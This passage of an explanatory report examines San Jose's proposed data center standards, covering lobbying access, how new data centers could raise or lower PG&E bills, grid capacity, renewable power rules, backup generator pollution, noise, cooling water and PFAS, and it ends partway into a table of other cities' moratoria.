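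Besides criticizing the meetings, Brammer accused Mahan of selling out the city to "his corporate donors". The contact figures can't be used to check that accusation because they cover meetings and calls, not campaign donations.

Davina Hurt, the government ethics specialist at Santa Clara University, made a more limited criticism, saying residents should be able to see "who was in the room and why". Hurt warned officials to judge what people tell them on its substance, not on how often they say it or how much money is behind it. Hurt also asked them to think about how a 30-minute private meeting looks to people who get three minutes to speak, Focal News reported.

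Mahan defends the meetings with lobbyists by saying that officials should record them and hear every group's technical concerns. This answers the demand for openness better than it answers the complaint about unequal access. The city's roughly 50 community meetings gave residents more time, but speaking for a few minutes in a crowded hall is very different from going through a draft with the person who runs the program. The city could make access more equal by publishing what each lobbyist asked it to change.

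The lobbying's effect is unclear. The council adopted a pause that the industry's trade group had opposed, and the planned standards would cover Google's project in Alviso. The pause itself appears to have left that project out, after Google met with Mahan and councilmembers about it. But the project was unlikely to win approval within three weeks anyway, so an exemption would have helped Google very little.

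## Whether new data centers raise or lower electricity bills

PG&E estimates that customers' bills could fall by 1% to 2% for each 1,000 megawatts of demand that new data centers add. The City of San José used that figure to promote its agreement with the utility. Many residents expect bills to rise. Mojadad listed higher bills among the reasons people dislike data centers, and speakers at the August listening session worried about the power grid.

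Either could happen. The result depends on whether data centers pay PG&E more than it costs to serve them.

### How a new customer changes other people's bills

Much of an electricity bill pays for lines, substations, wildfire prevention and other things that cost about the same however much power people use. A large new customer that shares these costs leaves less for everyone else to pay. But the customer may also need new lines, substations and power plants, which can cost more than it pays.

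As a formula:

Change in other customers' bills = (cost of serving the new customer − what the new customer pays) ÷ what other customers pay now

In an invented example, a utility collects $10 billion a year from its customers. New data centers with a maximum load of 1,000 megawatts use 7 billion kilowatt-hours a year and pay 12 cents for each, or $840 million. The power costs the utility 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $560 million, which leaves $280 million for the grid. If the new lines and substations cost $100 million a year, other customers' bills fall by $180 million, or 1.8%. If they cost $400 million a year, other customers' bills rise by $120 million, or 1.2%.

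Legislative staff gave a similar explanation in the Assembly Committee on Utilities and Energy's *SB 886 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis of a state bill on data center rates. Large customers lower other people's bills when the utility avoids expensive upgrades or makes those customers pay for them upfront. They can also lower bills by paying enough, for long enough, to cover the upgrades and the cost of their power.

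The staff also noted that customers connected directly to high-voltage transmission lines, as large data centers usually are, pay about 14 to 17 cents less than customers on the local network. Some of that gap is fair, because transmission customers don't use the local wires. But local customers' rates also include most of the cost of statewide policies such as wildfire prevention. A data center therefore contributes less to PG&E's fixed costs than its power use might suggest.

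### PG&E's estimate in dollars

A household that uses 500 kilowatt-hours a month at about 40 cents each pays around $200. By PG&E's estimate, it would save $2 to $4 a month for every 1,000 megawatts, or about $1.80 to $3.50 a month from the first ten projects under San Jose's agreement, which total 880 megawatts.

In November, state regulators approved a $456 million increase for PG&E that will add about $6 to the average monthly bill starting in January, according to Focal News' *California Regulators Approve $456 Million PG&E Rate Hike Despite Consumer Concerns* (2026). By PG&E's estimate, offsetting that increase would take 1,500 to 3,000 megawatts of new data centers.

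PG&E's *Rate Reducing Load Growth* (2026), a set of slides for state legislators, put the saving at 1% or more per 1,000 megawatts "under the right conditions". The slides don't define those conditions, but they call for large customers to pay the initial cost of connecting and to manage their demand. The Business Journal (2026) reported that in March Carla Peterman, the president of PG&E's parent company, gave the figure as roughly 1%.

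Jamie Court, president of the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, called a similar condition ("under the right circumstances") "the biggest hedge I've ever heard". The condition is reasonable, since no utility could promise savings regardless of the rules. But PG&E's prediction depends on regulators getting the rules right, and residents have no guarantee of that.

PG&E collects about $18 billion a year from its electricity customers, so the estimated 1% to 2% reduction in bills would be worth roughly $180 million to $360 million a year. Data centers drawing 1,000 megawatts all year would use 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours. To produce that saving, they would have to pay 2 to 4 cents more per kilowatt-hour than they cost to serve, or 3 to 6 cents if they ran at two-thirds load. That is plausible for a utility with rates as high as PG&E's, as long as other customers don't have to pay for much new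 construction.

Other customers might have to pay for grid improvements. PG&E has proposed $1.5 billion of improvements to the South Bay grid, according to the City of San José. Utilities often collect about 12% of an investment each year at first to cover depreciation, taxes and profit, which would be $180 million a year. If PG&E's savings estimate leaves out these costs and other customers paid all of them, the costs would cancel the low-end saving from the first 1,000 megawatts.

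PG&E's best argument is that the grid has spare capacity. Peterman said California's grid operates at about 45% of capacity because utilities built it for the hours of highest demand. Data centers run day and night, so they use capacity that would otherwise go unused. But they also run on the hottest evenings, when little is left. A data center that could switch to batteries or cut its use during those few hours would be much cheaper to serve.

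### What has happened to bills so far

California's regulators have found no rise in electricity rates due to data centers, according to the California State Assembly's *AI's Energy Impacts* (2026), a background paper for a January hearing. Legislative staff gave several reasons: data centers still use a small share of the state's power, regulators have often reviewed their connections one by one, and high prices have deterred many developers. Staff warned that data centers might still raise rates in the future.

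PG&E's residential rates were 11% lower in January 2026 than two years earlier, and the company says data centers are already lowering costs, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Utilities Have a Solution to Soaring Energy Prices*. New data centers can't have caused much of that drop. In September 2025, only 50 of the 9,600 megawatts in PG&E's plans had reached construction, and the company estimates that 50 megawatts would save a household 10 to 20 cents a month. Because so little had been built, the new projects don't explain PG&E's earlier rate increases either, which the company has attributed to rooftop solar and wildfire work.

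PG&E's *How Data Centers Like Amazon's Can Lower Electricity Bills* also cites a study of Amazon's data centers as independent proof that they don't raise costs. The consulting firm E3 did the study for Amazon. The study is useful evidence that some existing data centers cover their costs, but it can't show what will happen when a utility builds for several thousand megawatts at once.

Electricity bills have already risen in parts of the eastern United States with many data centers. PJM, the grid operator for about 67 million people from Chicago to New Jersey, holds auctions to secure enough power plants. According to the Assembly's staff, PJM's independent market monitor attributed about $9.3 billion of the $14 billion cost for 2025–26 to new data centers. Residential bills rose by 5% nationally in the year to October 2025, but by at least 10% in Virginia, Ohio and Illinois, which all have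 many data centers and are at least partly in PJM.

In PJM's auctions, every plant gets the same price, so a shortage caused by a few large customers raises costs for everyone. California has no auction like this. Its electricity suppliers mostly sign contracts with individual plants, so a shortage would still affect bills, but probably more slowly.

Some research supports PG&E's position. In 2025, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle found that US states where electricity demand grew faster between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price increases. But most of that growth came before the biggest wave of AI data centers, when many grids had spare capacity.

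Virginia's legislative auditors found in 2024 that data centers there were paying their full costs. They also projected that continued growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040, before inflation, because it would require more power plants and lines. Similarly, San Jose's existing data centers may well be holding bills down slightly, but the next 2,000 megawatts will need new lines and substations.

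### Who pays for the connection

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) sets most of PG&E's rates and decides who pays for new connections. PG&E used to negotiate each large connection separately and ask the CPUC to approve it. In July 2025 the CPUC adopted an interim version of a standard rule, Rule 30, for customers that connect directly to transmission lines. Under the decision, these customers must pay the initial cost of all their transmission facilities.

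PG&E normally refunds some of this initial payment once the customer starts paying for power, and other customers then cover the refunded cost through their rates. If a data center got its money back within a few years and closed, those customers would still be paying for its line. The interim rule left the terms of refunds to a later decision.

In the meantime, the commission has decided refunds case by case. In October 2025, it spread them over a longer period, as Downey Brand's *California Public Utilities Commission Stretches Out the Reimbursement Period* (2025) explains. It also removed an option for a 50% discount on connection costs. The Public Advocates Office, which represents customers before the commission, supported the changes as necessary protections, according to Energy Central's *CPUC Voting Meeting Results from October 30, 2025* (2025).

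PG&E asked to use its traditional refund formula for a 250-megawatt Google data center, according to Sam Wong, an energy lawyer. The Public Advocates Office objected and wanted terms like those the commission had set for Microsoft and another developer, STACK. The data center is probably Google's project in Alviso, San Jose's largest, which is the same size, though Google denies that the Alviso project is a data center.

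Governor Gavin Newsom signed seven data center bills in September 2026, according to LAist's *Newsom clamps down on California data centers* (2026). The main ones on electricity costs are Senate Bill 886 and Assembly Bill 2383. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) wrote that they require the CPUC to create special rates for data centers, which will have to:

- pay for the grid upgrades their connections trigger and for the added cost of their power;
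- make minimum payments even if they use less power than they asked for;
- pay a charge if they leave early;
- disclose whether they have applied for power elsewhere for the same project.

Data centers will also pay a larger share of wildfire costs, according to *California tightens oversight of data center energy use, grid costs* (Lawrence, 2026). That should narrow the gap between what they and other customers pay toward statewide policies.

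The new laws address most of the ways a data center could raise other people's bills, but the CPUC still has to write the rates. The June version of Senate Bill 886 gave it until July 2027. Utilities can sign interim agreements before then, so some of San Jose's first projects could get different terms from later ones. The laws also may not cover small data centers. Canary Media's *Major data center bills advance in California* (2026) described the bill, before it passed, as covering data centers of at least 25 megawatts, which would leave out the 20-megawatt one at Holger Way.

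PG&E and the Data Center Coalition opposed Senate Bill 886 in June, while The Utility Reform Network, a consumer group, supported it. The June version of the bill also required data centers to finance new clean power plants, and PG&E may have opposed it for that reason, despite its talk of "the right conditions".

Better evidence may arrive soon. A 2025 state law lets the CPUC study whether data centers shift costs to other customers, and any such study is due by 1 January 2027, according to the text GovBuddy reproduces. That deadline is less than four weeks after San Jose's vote on its standards.

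### If the demand never arrives

"Ghost load" is planners' term for power that developers request, often from several utilities at once, but never use. If a utility builds lines and power plants for that load, its other customers pay for them.

In the invented example above, the results would be:

| Data centers that arrive | Upgrades cost $100 million a year | Upgrades cost $400 million a year |
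|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 MW | Bills fall 1.8% | Bills rise 1.2% |
| Half | Bills fall 0.4% | Bills rise 2.6% |
| None | Bills rise 1.0% | Bills rise 4.0% |

These figures assume that the utility builds everything in advance and that no developer has to pay a minimum charge or exit fee.

PG&E's list of possible data center projects grew from 5.5 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 8.7 in May 2025, according to PG&E (2025), and to 10 by July. It fell to 9.6 in September and reached 12.7 in July 2026. *PG&E says it has 12.7 GW in data center pipeline* (Penrod, 2026) reports that executives attributed the fluctuations to stricter vetting.

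PG&E has said 10 gigawatts of data centers could cut bills by 10% or more, about $20 a month for the household above. But in September 2025, only 1.65 gigawatts had reached final engineering or construction. If PG&E connected just those projects, the household would save $3.30 to $6.60 a month.

State planners also expect much less data center growth than developers have requested. Developers have asked for 18.7 gigawatts of capacity across California, CalMatters (2025) reported. The California Energy Commission's latest forecast includes close to 5 gigawatts of growth on the main state grid over 20 years. The state chose not to base its power plant planning on individual requests to utilities. Assembly staff estimated that including those requests would have cost about $500 million for 2026–27, with no certainty that the data centers would be there to cover that cost.

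Charging developers for the capacity they reserve seems to discourage speculative requests. In Indiana and Ohio, developers must pay for at least 85% of the transmission service they request, for at least ten years, even if they use less. AEP Ohio's projected demand fell by half after the utility introduced its new terms. California's minimum payments and exit charges should work similarly if the CPUC sets them high enough.

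### Power lines and the fear of blackouts

San Jose needs more transmission for these projects. LS Power is building two 1,000-megawatt lines and plans to switch them on in mid-2028. Developers can't use them straight away, because PG&E must first build extra equipment to connect customers. PG&E's proposed $1.5 billion of improvements also includes two new substations in north San Jose, one in Edenvale in the south, and larger ones downtown.

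Data centers could use up much of the new capacity, since by July 2025 developers had requested about as much power for them in the San Jose area as both lines can carry. The 1.2 gigawatts of data centers that Deborah York fears in Alviso would take 60% of that capacity. But many of the requests may be ghost load, meaning projects that will never be built. An earlier PG&E study identified 740 megawatts of projects in Silicon Valley and the surrounding Bay Area that had reached final design, according to Lightwave's *PG&E scales energy capabilities*.

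A shortage of local capacity is more likely to cause delays than blackouts, because a utility can refuse to connect a data center until the lines can carry its load, as Santa Clara's utility has done. Another 2,000 megawatts would add nearly 4% to California's record demand of about 52,000 megawatts, an increase planners can prepare for if they know it is coming.

A less familiar risk is that many data centers could disconnect at once. On 10 July 2024, a failed lightning arrestor caused six brief faults within 82 seconds on a transmission line in the eastern United States. Nearby data centers switched to backup power to protect their servers, which suddenly cut demand on the grid by about 1,500 megawatts. Power plants were then producing more than customers were using, which can damage equipment or make other parts of the grid shut down.

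Grid operators stabilized the system without serious trouble, but they had only planned for losing a big power plant, not that much demand. If Alviso had 1.2 gigawatts of data centers on the same few lines, a fault there could disconnect almost as much demand. California's grid operator is studying how well large customers can stay connected through brief faults. Until it has rules for this, spreading data centers across several parts of the grid would reduce the risk.

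### What a renewable power rule achieves

The emissions reduction from the renewable power rule that KQED described would depend on when and where the power is generated, and on whether the rule leads to new power plants.

Suppose a 99-megawatt data center runs at full load, and its operator calls it fully renewable after buying enough power from a solar farm to match its use over a year. If the farm produces power for ten hours a day, the data center depends on the rest of the grid for the other fourteen, when California burns a lot of gas. During its ten hours, the farm would produce an average of nearly 240 megawatts, and the surplus would go to other customers. The surplus cuts emissions when it replaces gas power, but it may not replace any on mild, sunny days, when California often has more solar power than it can use.

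Large technology companies have already tried annual matching. S&P Global, whose findings the Assembly's staff cited, found that plants that emit carbon supplied 20% to 35% of the additional power that Google and Microsoft needed. Amazon matched all its electricity use with renewable power in 2023, and emissions from its direct operations still rose by 7% that year, but this is a poor test of electricity purchases because Amazon also runs a huge delivery fleet.

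Matching supply to demand every hour would do more. Microsoft has an agreement to do this for a data center in Washington state, where hydropower is plentiful. In San Jose, a developer would probably need batteries or a costly mix of solar, wind and geothermal power. The June version of Senate Bill 886 required data centers to fund new zero-carbon sources for at least half of their hourly needs. Committee staff recommended removing that requirement, partly because suppliers might buy more power than they needed and pass on the cost in higher bills.

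San Jose's rule may change less than it seems to. The standard supply from San José Clean Energy, the city's own electricity supplier, is already at least 62% renewable and nearly 90% carbon-free. Switching a data center to the fully renewable option would raise its carbon-free share by only about ten percentage points. Even that gain would mostly be a change in accounting if the supplier gave the data center renewable power it already buys and left other customers with less. To cut emissions, the city would need to require power from new plants, preferably generated during the hours when the data center uses it.

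### What San Jose can control

The city has little control over its residents' PG&E bills. State and federal regulators decide what data centers pay for the grid, and PG&E spreads its costs across northern and central California. A data center in Fresno can therefore raise or lower bills in San Jose, even if San Jose's council bans data centers in the city. By PG&E's estimate, stopping all of the first ten projects would change a $200 bill by less than $4 a month.

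San Jose has more control over San José Clean Energy. If the supplier bought power for a 99-megawatt data center that opened late or never opened, its other customers could have to pay for that power. The supplier can protect them by requiring data centers to sign long contracts and pay deposits and exit fees. The city can also take part in the CPUC's cases and argue for strict refund terms.

San Jose's permits give the city some influence over the grid. Its standards could require data centers to have batteries or a plan for using less power when electricity is in short supply. The city could also limit how much load it allows in one area. The usage reports it plans to require would show how actual demand compares with what was promised.

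Concern about bills is a weak reason for a long moratorium. The CPUC's new rates can apply to a project that San Jose approves this winter, unless its developer has already agreed to other terms with PG&E. A one-year delay would let the council see those rates before approving more projects, but the city can get much of the same protection by requiring each developer to accept the new rates in a development agreement.

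## Air pollution, noise and water use near the sites

San Jose has little say over electricity bills, but it decides how close data centers can be to homes. The best local evidence on the air pollution and noise that neighbors would be exposed to comes from state reviews of two projects the city has approved.

The California Energy Commission's *San Jose Data Center Draft Environmental Impact Report* (2021) covers Microsoft's site on Alviso-Milpitas Road, with 224 natural gas generators of 0.45 megawatts each. The commission's *Great Oaks South Backup Generating Facility Small Power Plant Exemption* (2021) covers Equinix's three buildings on Great Oaks Boulevard, which would have 36 diesel generators of 3.25 megawatts each, plus three small ones for alarms and lighting. Most of the figures are forecasts from the companies' models, which state staff checked.

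### What backup generators emit and how often they run

Gas and diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, carbon monoxide, fine particles and organic gases. Nitrogen dioxide, one of the nitrogen oxides, irritates the airways and can set off asthma. Fine particles reach deep into the lungs. Diesel exhaust also contains more than 40 toxic substances, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) considers it likely to cause cancer.

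San Jose has little room for more air pollution. The monitor on Jackson Street recorded yearly averages of 9.1 to 12.9 micrograms of fine particles per cubic meter between 2018 and 2020, when the limit was 12. Wildfire smoke probably caused much of the excess.

Generators run mostly for tests. California allows 50 hours of testing a year for each emergency diesel engine. Equinix proposed a limit of 20 hours and expected to rarely need more than 12. It would test its 39 generators one at a time, so at 12 hours each per year, one would be running for about nine hours a week. Microsoft would run each of its gas generators for 20 minutes every two weeks.

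Outages add less in most years. Two other Equinix data centers nearby ran their generators for a total of one hour each between 2016 and September 2020. But in a regional air district survey of 45 data centers, 20 had used generators for something besides testing during the 13 months to September 2020, which included a severe heat wave. Generators at those 20 ran for 0.07% of the time, or about 6.7 hours each. Three-quarters of that running time was in August and September 2020.

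Robert Sarvey, who intervened in the Great Oaks case, concluded from the survey that a data center had a 44% chance of using its generators during that period. State staff had earlier estimated a 1.6% yearly chance of an outage at a data center in neighboring Santa Clara. Sarvey counted every use except testing, in an unusually bad year, while the staff estimate covered only local grid failures, so the survey is the better guide to generator use during a heat wave.

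Microsoft's generators could run far more than Equinix's. The company wanted permission to run each one for up to 500 hours a year to reduce demand on the grid when power is short, which PG&E pays customers to do. If Microsoft used all those hours, the industry's usual assurance that backup generators hardly ever run would not apply to that site.

### From running hours to cancer risk

Microsoft used the full 500 hours, plus nine for testing, to estimate the health risk from its site, and state staff accepted the results. The calculation went roughly like this:

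1. **Running time:** 224 generators of 0.45 megawatts, running for 509 hours at full power, would produce about 51,300 megawatt-hours a year.
2. **Emissions:** They would release 2.22 tons of nitrogen oxides and 0.23 tons of fine particles. Vehicles, two diesel generators and other sources would bring the site's totals to 3.8 and 0.3 tons. The air district's threshold is 10 tons for each.
3. **Concentrations:** A computer model used five years of hourly weather records to estimate how much of the toxic substances in the exhaust would reach each location.
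4. **Risk:** Microsoft assumed that a person lived at the most exposed home for 30 years, starting before birth.

The most exposed home is on Murphy Ranch Road in Milpitas, about 0.3 miles from the site. The estimated added cancer risk from living there for 30 years near the generators was 0.30 in a million, below the air district's threshold of 10 in a million for a single source.

The estimated risk to that home from 17 months of construction was 4.13 in a million, mainly because of diesel equipment. That is about 14 times the estimated risk from running the data center, though still below the threshold. Construction rules therefore matter more than one would think from the debate over generators.

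Risk also depends heavily on distance. At the most exposed point on the edge of Microsoft's site, the risk from operation was 3.38 in a million, 11 times the figure for the nearest home. Three of the city's pending applications would put a data center on the same site as apartment towers. Residents there would live much closer to the exhaust than anyone on Murphy Ranch Road, so the council can infer very little about their risk from Microsoft's low figure.

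Nitrogen dioxide also comes much closer to its limits than cancer risk does. With every generator at full power in the worst hour, modeled nitrogen dioxide, including pollution already in the air, reached 90% of the state's one-hour limit and 93% of the federal one.

### Diesel compared with gas

Dividing each project's yearly emissions by the electricity its generators would produce gives a rough comparison. The comparison assumes that Equinix tests all its generators at full power for 20 hours a year.

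| Pollutant | Microsoft's gas generators (pounds per megawatt-hour) | Equinix's diesel generators (pounds per megawatt-hour) |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.09 | 13.7 |
| Fine particles | 0.009 | 0.047 |
| Organic gases | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| Carbon monoxide | 1.7 | 1.6 |

Equinix's generators have filters for particles and a catalyst that removes nitrogen oxides. The catalyst has to warm up first, so the state calculated nitrogen oxide emissions as if it were not working. This assumption is cautious but reasonable for short tests. Once the catalyst is hot, a diesel generator that meets the strictest federal standard emits about 1.5 pounds of nitrogen oxides per megawatt-hour, which is still about 17 times the gas figure.

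The difference also appears in the air near the sites. Testing a single diesel generator at Great Oaks would bring nitrogen dioxide to 86% of the state's one-hour limit, nearly as high as it would be with all 224 gas generators running at Microsoft's site. The two sites have different layouts and background pollution, so this comparison is also rough.

In the Great Oaks case, the California Energy Commission found that gas engines would be environmentally superior to diesel ones, with much lower effects on air quality. It approved the diesel engines, whose effects it had already concluded would be below the thresholds. State law doesn't require an agency to insist on the cleaner alternative in that situation.

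Diesel's main advantage is that it is stored on site. Equinix would keep a 9,200-gallon tank under each large generator, enough for at least 30 hours at full demand, so the generators could run even if an earthquake broke a gas pipeline. Sarvey argued that gas supplies are more reliable. Microsoft planned connections to two separate pipelines, which would help if one failed but not if an earthquake broke both.

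Gas engines lose any climate advantage if they run much longer. At 509 hours a year, Microsoft's engines would release roughly 25,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide, compared with 1,834 from Equinix's testing. Microsoft now plans to use renewable natural gas, which is made from waste. The climate benefit of this gas depends on its source.

Since December 2020, the air district has expected large new emergency diesel generators to meet the strictest federal standard, so the choice of fuel could matter more to neighbors than another rule about diesel controls.

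### Why so many projects stop at 99 megawatts

Microsoft sought an exemption from state licensing that covers backup plants of 50 to 100 megawatts. Projects stop at 99 megawatts to qualify for it. The Energy Commission can grant the exemption only if it finds that the plant would cause no substantial harm to the environment or energy resources.

The limit applies to the most power the buildings can draw, not to the generators' combined rating. Equinix's 39 generators have a combined peak rating of 118.5 megawatts, but the commission counted them as 99 because the buildings can't draw more than that. Permanent electrical equipment has to enforce the limit. Equinix also can't send the power elsewhere, or increase the buildings' demand, without going back to the commission.

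The exemption spares the developer state licensing but not environmental review. Both San Jose projects got a full environmental impact report, and the Great Oaks case included an evidentiary hearing with cross-examination. After an exemption, though, the city and the air district have to set and enforce most of the conditions. The reporter Aaron Cantu was therefore only partly fair in calling the exemption a "sort of loophole" that has left "a pretty lax environment" in KQED's *How the Bay Area's AI Boom Is Fueling a Dirty Energy Dilemma*.

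The rule also gives developers a reason to divide large projects. Prologis plans four 99-megawatt data centers, and each could qualify for an exemption if the commission treated its generators as a separate plant, but Prologis would need a state license if the commission counted all the generators as one plant of nearly 400 megawatts.

The commission does not review data centers smaller than 50 megawatts, such as the 20-megawatt one at Holger Way, which the city also exempted from environmental review.

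### How several sites can add up

State staff added up the cancer risk from pollution sources within 1,000 feet of the most exposed home near Microsoft's site. The total was 27.9 in a million, below the threshold of 100 for all local sources together. Roads and railways accounted for 17, existing businesses and other fixed sources for about 10.5, and the data center for 0.3.

At one location east of the site, however, traffic alone contributed 1.27 micrograms of fine particles per cubic meter, more than the 0.8 that the air district allows from all local sources. The data center would add 0.0048. Staff called that "essentially zero" and concluded that the project wasn't responsible for the problem.

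That is a sensible conclusion about one project, but if every review reaches it, nobody has to reduce the total.

The added cancer risk might be small even from several sites combined. If 12 data centers like Microsoft's were all as close to one home as Microsoft's is to Murphy Ranch Road, which is hardly possible, together they would add a risk of 3.6 in a million. Residents who want a cumulative study have more reason to worry about a blackout, when every generator could start at once.

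Deborah York, of Alviso, fears 1.2 gigawatts of data centers there. At the emission rates above, gas generators supplying that much power would release about 100 pounds of nitrogen oxides an hour. Diesel generators would release more than 16,000 pounds an hour before their catalysts warmed up and about 1,800 pounds an hour afterward. Microsoft's whole site would release about 7,600 pounds a year.

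The existing reviews do not model emissions during a power outage. At Great Oaks, the commission decided that doing so would be too speculative, because nobody could know how many generators would run, for how long or in what weather. The air district had asked it to use evidence from past outages. Sarvey argued that if testing one generator used up most of the nitrogen dioxide limit, running many of them would probably exceed it.

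Sarvey didn't prove that, and hot catalysts would help. But the commission's objection to modeling is weak, because its own staff accepted Microsoft's model of all 224 generators running at once. Microsoft modeled this because it planned to use the generators to relieve the grid. The same method could estimate the worst case for a blackout, even if it couldn't predict a typical one.

Offsetting nitrogen oxides can also hide a local effect. Equinix's generator tests would release 16.24 tons a year, above the 10-ton threshold. The air district requires an equal reduction elsewhere in the Bay Area, so the review counted the generators' contribution as zero. That reduction can make up for the generators' effect on ozone, which forms across a region, but it doesn't clean the air next to them.

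A useful cumulative study would therefore estimate hourly levels of nitrogen dioxide and fine particles when all the generators in an area are running in still weather. It would cover the area beyond 1,000 feet and include traffic. It should also measure the air before and after the data centers open. The Jackson Street monitor is 5.5 miles from Microsoft's site, too far away to detect a short peak in Alviso.

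### What population studies have estimated

In December 2024, researchers at the University of California, Riverside, and the California Institute of Technology estimated the harm from Virginia's data center generators across a whole region, rather than the risk at one home. They linked the generators to 14,000 additional cases of asthma symptoms and $300 million in health costs, KQED reported.

The researchers used an EPA model to estimate how emissions spread between counties, how much illness results and what it costs, rather than counting patients. They assumed that the generators released about a tenth of the pollution their permits allowed each year. The model counts each episode of asthma symptoms, such as needing an inhaler, as a case, so one person can account for many of the 14,000.

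The result depends heavily on the assumed emissions. If the generators released a twentieth of the permitted amount, the estimates would fall by about half. According to Cantu, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business lobby, has responded that worries about backup generators are overblown because the generators run so rarely. Virginia's legislative auditors found in 2024 that such generators added little to regional pollution. But even a small share of a region's pollution can have high health costs when millions of people breathe it.

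In November 2025, the research group Next 10 and UC Riverside estimated that California's data centers caused about $45 million in health costs in 2019 and $155 million in 2023, and projected up to $266 million by 2028. These figures include pollution from the power plants that supply the data centers as well as from generators. Researchers from the Virginia study took part and used similar methods, so the estimates are more an extension of that work than an independent check on it.

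Neither study shows what would happen in San Jose, because most of Virginia's generators are older diesel models without catalysts for nitrogen oxides, while new ones in San Jose have to be much cleaner. The studies do show that looking only at the nearest home isn't enough, because many people far from a data center each breathe a tiny amount of its pollution, and a review of one site doesn't add up those effects.

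### Noise

Most of a data center's everyday noise comes from cooling fans, which run day and night. Generator tests are louder but shorter. San Jose limits noise from an industrial site to 55 decibels next to homes, 60 next to a business and 70 next to another industrial property. The limits do not apply when generators are running in an emergency.

For Great Oaks, the model predicted a maximum of 50 decibels at the nearest homes, about 640 feet away, and 58 decibels at the nearest businesses when one generator is tested at full load.

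Decibels are logarithmic, so adding the data center's 50 decibels to the existing night level of about 55 near those homes gives only about 56, an increase most people wouldn't notice. In a quieter neighborhood with a night level of 40, the same data center would raise the level to just over 50 and sound about twice as loud as everything else.

The margin below the city's limit may also be less than five decibels. The 55-decibel limit in the city's general plan is a 24-hour average that counts night noise as 10 decibels louder than it is. By that measure, a steady hum of about 49 decibels reaches the limit. The California Energy Commission compared a daytime level of 50 decibels with the limit and said the nights would be quieter because Equinix wouldn't test generators then. The commission didn't give a figure for the fans alone.

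Noise from several sites can also add up. Two data centers that each produce 50 decibels at the same home produce 53 together, and four produce 56, which exceeds a 55-decibel limit that each would meet on its own.

Construction is louder. At Great Oaks, the state expected it to raise noise by up to 15 decibels at adjacent businesses and 5 at the nearest homes, and limited the work to weekdays between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. Mimi Patterson, who has lived in the nearby Santa Teresa neighborhood for 26 years, told KQED during construction that she heard the noise and that there was more dust in people's backyards.

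### Three ways to cool a building

Nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat. An air-cooled data center removes that heat with fans and dry coils. This uses almost no water, but it uses more electricity on hot days, and the extra fans make more noise. Evaporative cooling uses less electricity because evaporating water carries away a lot of heat. Evaporative systems can use recycled water instead of drinking water.

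San Jose has approved all three. The figures below come from the City of San José and the state's review of Microsoft's project. The household figures are based on an assumed 180 to 300 gallons a day per home.

| Site | Cooling | Water per day | Same as the use of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Oaks and Fortune Drive data centers | Air | Almost none for cooling | — |
| Rue Ferrari research site, 49 MW | Evaporative chillers | 26,360 gallons of drinking water | 90–150 homes |
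| Microsoft data center, 99 MW | Air, with wet pads above 75°F | About 378,000 gallons, nearly all recycled | 1,260–2,100 homes |

The higher household figure, 300 gallons, is the EPA's estimate for an average American family. The lower one is for three people using 60 gallons each, which is closer to recent water use in California.

The city says the Rue Ferrari site would raise water demand in the local water company's service area by about 0.017%. But that forecast depends on the site evaporating far less water than it could. Removing one megawatt of heat by evaporation takes about 9,400 gallons of water a day. If the site drew 49 megawatts around the clock and removed all of the heat that way, it would need about 460,000 gallons a day, more than 17 times the forecast.

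The laboratory will almost certainly use less water than its maximum, because laboratories rarely run at full capacity and the chillers may need little water in cool weather. But the gap is large enough that the city should compare the forecast with meter readings. It should check the hottest days as well as the yearly total, because evaporative cooling needs the most water when gardens and reservoirs also need it most.

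If Microsoft's site had used drinking water instead of recycled water, it would have used 14 times as much drinking water as Rue Ferrari. But recycled water that evaporates from a cooling pad can't be turned into drinking water. The regional water agency already purifies treated wastewater at a plant next to Microsoft's site and hopes to make more of it drinkable.

The city council in neighboring Santa Clara pushed for stricter water and air pollution rules for new data centers, according to KQED's *Santa Clara, California’s Capital of Data Centers, Weighs More Regulations*.

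### What goes down the drain

When water evaporates, its salts and minerals stay behind. Operators drain some of the remaining water to the sewer and replace it before the minerals damage the equipment. They also add chemicals to prevent corrosion, mineral deposits and bacteria such as *Legionella*, some of which also enter the sewer.

If Rue Ferrari reused its cooling water until the minerals were five times as concentrated, it would drain about a fifth of its supply, or 5,300 gallons a day. Microsoft's site would drain about 75,000 gallons a day at the same concentration. It might have to drain more, because recycled water starts out saltier. The regional wastewater plant treats roughly 100 million gallons a day, so it can easily handle the volume. The more important questions are which chemicals are in the water and whether the plant can remove them. Masheika Allgood says nobody has studied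 this.

PFAS, the long-lasting chemicals that Mahan wants to ban, are the hardest to deal with, because ordinary sewage treatment doesn't destroy them. A data center can contain them in several places:

- **Immersion fluids:** Some operators submerge servers in a liquid that boils and condenses, and many of these liquids are PFAS. The systems are sealed, so the main risks are leaks, spills and disposal. 3M, a major producer, decided to stop making PFAS by the end of 2025.
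- **Refrigerants:** Refrigerants that count as PFAS leak into the air as gases, and some break down into trifluoroacetic acid, a long-lasting chemical that returns to the ground in rain.
- **Fire suppression:** Some systems release a fluorinated gas or vapor that doesn't damage electronics. It normally escapes only in a fire, an accidental release or a leak.

None of these normally goes down the drain. An ordinary evaporative cooling system uses water and treatment chemicals, and it doesn't need PFAS to work. A data center with such a system could still send water with a high concentration of PFAS to the sewer, because recycled water often contains traces of PFAS from homes and businesses, and evaporation would leave most of it behind. If evaporation concentrated the water fivefold, each gallon drained would contain about five times as much PFAS as a gallon of the original water, even if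 the data center had added none.

The city would need to test the water entering a data center as well as the water leaving it. Otherwise it could blame an operator for chemicals that came from the public supply, or miss ones the operator had added. Sewer tests also wouldn't detect refrigerant leaks. To detect those, the city would need to know which refrigerants a data center uses and how much the operator has to replace each year.

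## What happened after other cities paused data centers

Other American cities had been pausing data center projects since at least the spring of 2026, months before San Jose did. By early December, several of those pauses had reached their end dates. Councils usually extended them, but one expired with no new rules to replace it, and another became a permanent ban.

The table lists ten other cities in the order they acted, followed by San Jose.

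| City | Start (2026) | First length | What it covers | Projects already proposed | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulsa | March | Nine months | New data centers | One large project exempt | Due to end in December |
| Oakley | April | 45 days | New data centers | Developer had already dropped its plan | Extended to April 2027 |
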